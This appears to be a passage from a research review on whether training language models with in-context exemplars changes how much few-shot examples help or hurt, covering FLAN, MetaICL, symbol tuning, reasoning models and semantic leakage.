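On the eight familiar tasks, exemplars raise the score of the model that trained with them by one point and lower the other model's score by ten. Four of these tasks involve classifying whether one sentence follows from another. On MMLU, exemplars again help one model and hurt the other. The two models have the same design and pretraining, so the difference comes from the training prompts. This controlled comparison is evidence that exemplars can be unfamiliar to a tuned model and that training with them can remove the harm.

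Exemplars in the prompt do not always hurt a model that was trained without them. On BIG-Bench Hard, they raised one such model's score by three points when it answered directly and by almost five when it wrote out its reasoning. The scores do not show whether the losses on other tests came from wrong answers or unreadable ones.

Longpre and colleagues found that adding as little as 5% exemplar prompts to the training improved zero-shot scores, although they had expected training with exemplars to make the model worse without them. Scores with and without exemplars both peaked when exemplar prompts made up somewhere between 10% and 90% of the training.

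The team also trained the 3-billion-parameter T5 on other collections. After training on the prompt collection behind T0, exemplars lowered the model's MMLU score from 46.1 to 34.1, which fits the idea that exemplars were unfamiliar to it. After training on Super-Natural Instructions, exemplars lowered its score on the familiar tasks from 50.3 to 42.2. This result is harder to interpret because the paper describes the collection as designed for few-shot prompts in one place and for zero-shot prompts in another.

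Training with exemplars also doesn't guarantee that a model will benefit from them in the prompt. OPT-IML-Max, a 175-billion-parameter model, was trained on prompts both with and without exemplars, yet it scored 49.1 on MMLU without exemplars and 47.1 with them.

### Practice with exemplars

Google's researchers had already tried training FLAN, their 137-billion-parameter model, with exemplars. In one experiment in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, they put up to 16 exemplars in both the training and test prompts. FLAN scored higher on every type of task than it did zero-shot, although it had not trained on the type being tested. The gains were especially large for translation, factual questions and turning data into text, possibly because exemplars show what a complex answer should look like.

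FLAN therefore still benefited from exemplars after instruction tuning. But the experiment cannot show how much training with exemplars contributed to that benefit, because the team did not give exemplars to a version trained without them. Longpre and colleagues trained a small T5 model on FLAN's 2021 collection, and it lost 12 points on familiar tasks when it received exemplars. They describe that collection as tuned for zero-shot prompts, so the model may have lost points for lack of practice with exemplars, but it is also far smaller than FLAN, which could explain the loss instead.

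In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 Large, a model with 770 million parameters, on prompts that contained 16 exemplars and a new item from the same task, with no instruction. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same tasks one item at a time. Neither copy was trained on the test tasks. The table gives accuracy for question answering and macro-F1 for the other tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

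| Training tasks → test tasks | Untuned, zero-shot | Untuned, 16 exemplars | Trained without exemplars, zero-shot | Trained with exemplars, 16 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification → classification | 34.2 | 37.4 | 37.3 | 43.4 |
| Other tasks → classification | 34.2 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 38.1 |
| Question answering → question answering | 40.2 | 40.1 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| Other tasks → whether one sentence follows from another | 25.5 | 34.0 | 40.7 | 49.0 |
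| Other tasks → recognising paraphrases | 34.2 | 33.7 | 30.6 | 33.1 |

In the first row, exemplars helped the untuned model about as much as training on 43 other classification tasks did. The copy trained with exemplars scored six points higher than either. Training on other kinds of task raised classification scores by less than one point. On question answering, the two trained copies scored almost the same, which fits the claim that fine-tuning on similar tasks can make exemplars unnecessary.

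The variety of the training tasks also mattered. In a test with only 13 tasks, a varied set raised the score with examples in the prompt from 38.2 to 45.6, while a set limited to sentiment, topics and hate speech raised it only to 38.8.

These comparisons change two things at once, because the copy trained without exemplars was also tested without them. Its score with exemplars would show how much of the gain came from training with them, but the comparisons omit that score. On 12 tasks with written instructions in the prompt, which model did better depended on the scoring method. The untuned model scored 45.2 with exemplars, and the model trained with exemplars scored 43.2. With channel scoring, the model trained with exemplars led by 46.9 to 39.6.

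Fine-tuning may also teach a model to use only part of the information in the examples. In the random-label tests in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replacing the examples' texts with unrelated sentences lowered accuracy for every model except MetaICL with direct scoring. It may have learned to rely mainly on the labels and the format.

### Training on labels without meaning

To make a model learn the rule as well, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, removed every clue to the task except the exemplars. Their training prompts had no instructions, and the labels were arbitrary words, numbers or strings of characters, so a model could tell what "foo" and "bar" meant only by comparing the exemplars.

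They applied this training to Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned model, and tested it on 11 tasks that neither round of tuning had included. Every test prompt contained four examples per class. The table shows average accuracy in percent before and after symbol tuning.

| Model | Ordinary labels, with instruction | Arbitrary labels, with instruction | Arbitrary labels, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
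| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Random guessing would score 42.4%. With arbitrary labels, a model without exemplars could only guess, so any score above chance reflects what the model learned from the exemplars. When the prompt also had an instruction, the 8B model learned nothing from the exemplars before symbol tuning, but scored almost 16 points above chance afterwards.

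The table compares each model before and after additional training, so some of the improvement could come from additional training of any kind. But general training probably wouldn't add 14 points to the 62B model's score with arbitrary labels and only one point with ordinary labels. The change in the training prompts is a much better explanation.

Symbol tuning lowered the 8B model's accuracy with ordinary labels by six points. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small model overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. It may have learned to treat every label as arbitrary, even when the label's usual meaning would have helped.

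*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* had found that instruction tuning made PaLM models worse at following flipped labels. Symbol tuning also improved this ability, by 26.5 points for the smallest model and 34.0 for the largest, which brought the models back to at least the level of their base versions. On average, however, they were still not significantly better than guessing.

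### Reasoning models

This literature has no comparable experiment for reasoning models, and the evidence from released models is mixed. DeepSeek warns that examples in the prompt make R1 worse, but the passage that Datbot quotes gives no scores or tasks, so it is unclear how much worse R1 gets or whether the warning applies to classification.

In McLaren and colleagues' test on political texts, R1 gained more from exemplars than any other model, including Llama 3.1 70B. The largest model in the test had 72 billion parameters, so this R1 was most likely the 70B version built from a Llama model, not the one DeepSeek's warning describes. If DeepSeek's extra training made exemplars harmful, one would expect this version to gain less than Llama 3.1 70B, but it gained more. However, the two models may come from different Llama releases, and most of R1's gain came from a single task.

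Guo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having each model answer both directly and after written reasoning. When the models reasoned first, exemplars helped GPT-5.2 more on all five datasets and no longer hurt Qwen3-8B on any. Written reasoning therefore does not by itself make exemplars harmful. The comparison does not test the effect of reasoning training, since each model's weights were the same in both conditions.

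If such training does cause losses, one reason may be that prompts with exemplars are unfamiliar to the model. A model trained mostly on single problems may develop the same weakness that appeared in T5. Another possible reason is a conflict of styles. Pushkin and colleagues found that one model was less accurate in mathematics with another writer's solutions than with its own. This conflict should matter less when exemplars have only labels, because they contain no reasoning to imitate. Training two copies of one reasoning model, one with exemplars in the prompts and one without, would directly test whether unfamiliar prompts are the cause.

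### Whether tuning increases topic leakage

Fine-tuning could also affect what a model picks up from the prompt. Gonen and colleagues found more semantic leakage in tuned Llama models than in their base versions, and suspect that tuning encourages specific, content-rich replies. A model that has learned to add detail may take it from anything in the prompt, including an example about another subject. But Köprü and colleagues found no consistent increase in leaked tone after tuning. Both studies compared released models, whose tuning changed much more than the level of detail in their replies.

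The hypothesis is more plausible for some kinds of tuning than for others. Much of the training for FLAN and T0 used tasks with short, fixed answers such as "yes" and "no", where extra detail would count as an error. Training on people's preferences between longer replies is more likely to reward detail. Grouping both under "instruction tuning" in a study could hide an effect that only one of them has.

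The increase may also have occurred because tuning strengthens associations between words more generally. The tuned PaLM models relied more than their base versions on what labels ordinarily mean. Stronger associations could lead a model to mention eucalyptus leaves when the text mentions koalas, even if nothing in its training had rewarded detail.

Researchers could test the reward for detail by training two copies of a base model on the same requests, one with detailed answers and the other with plain ones, and comparing their leakage. If both leaked equally, the reward for detail would not be the cause. They could test the other explanation by measuring leakage before and after symbol tuning, which makes a model rely less on the ordinary meaning of labels.

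A model that may output only "health" or "trade" cannot add detail. For classification, the hypothesis therefore predicts more leakage mainly in explanations and in labels that the model words itself.
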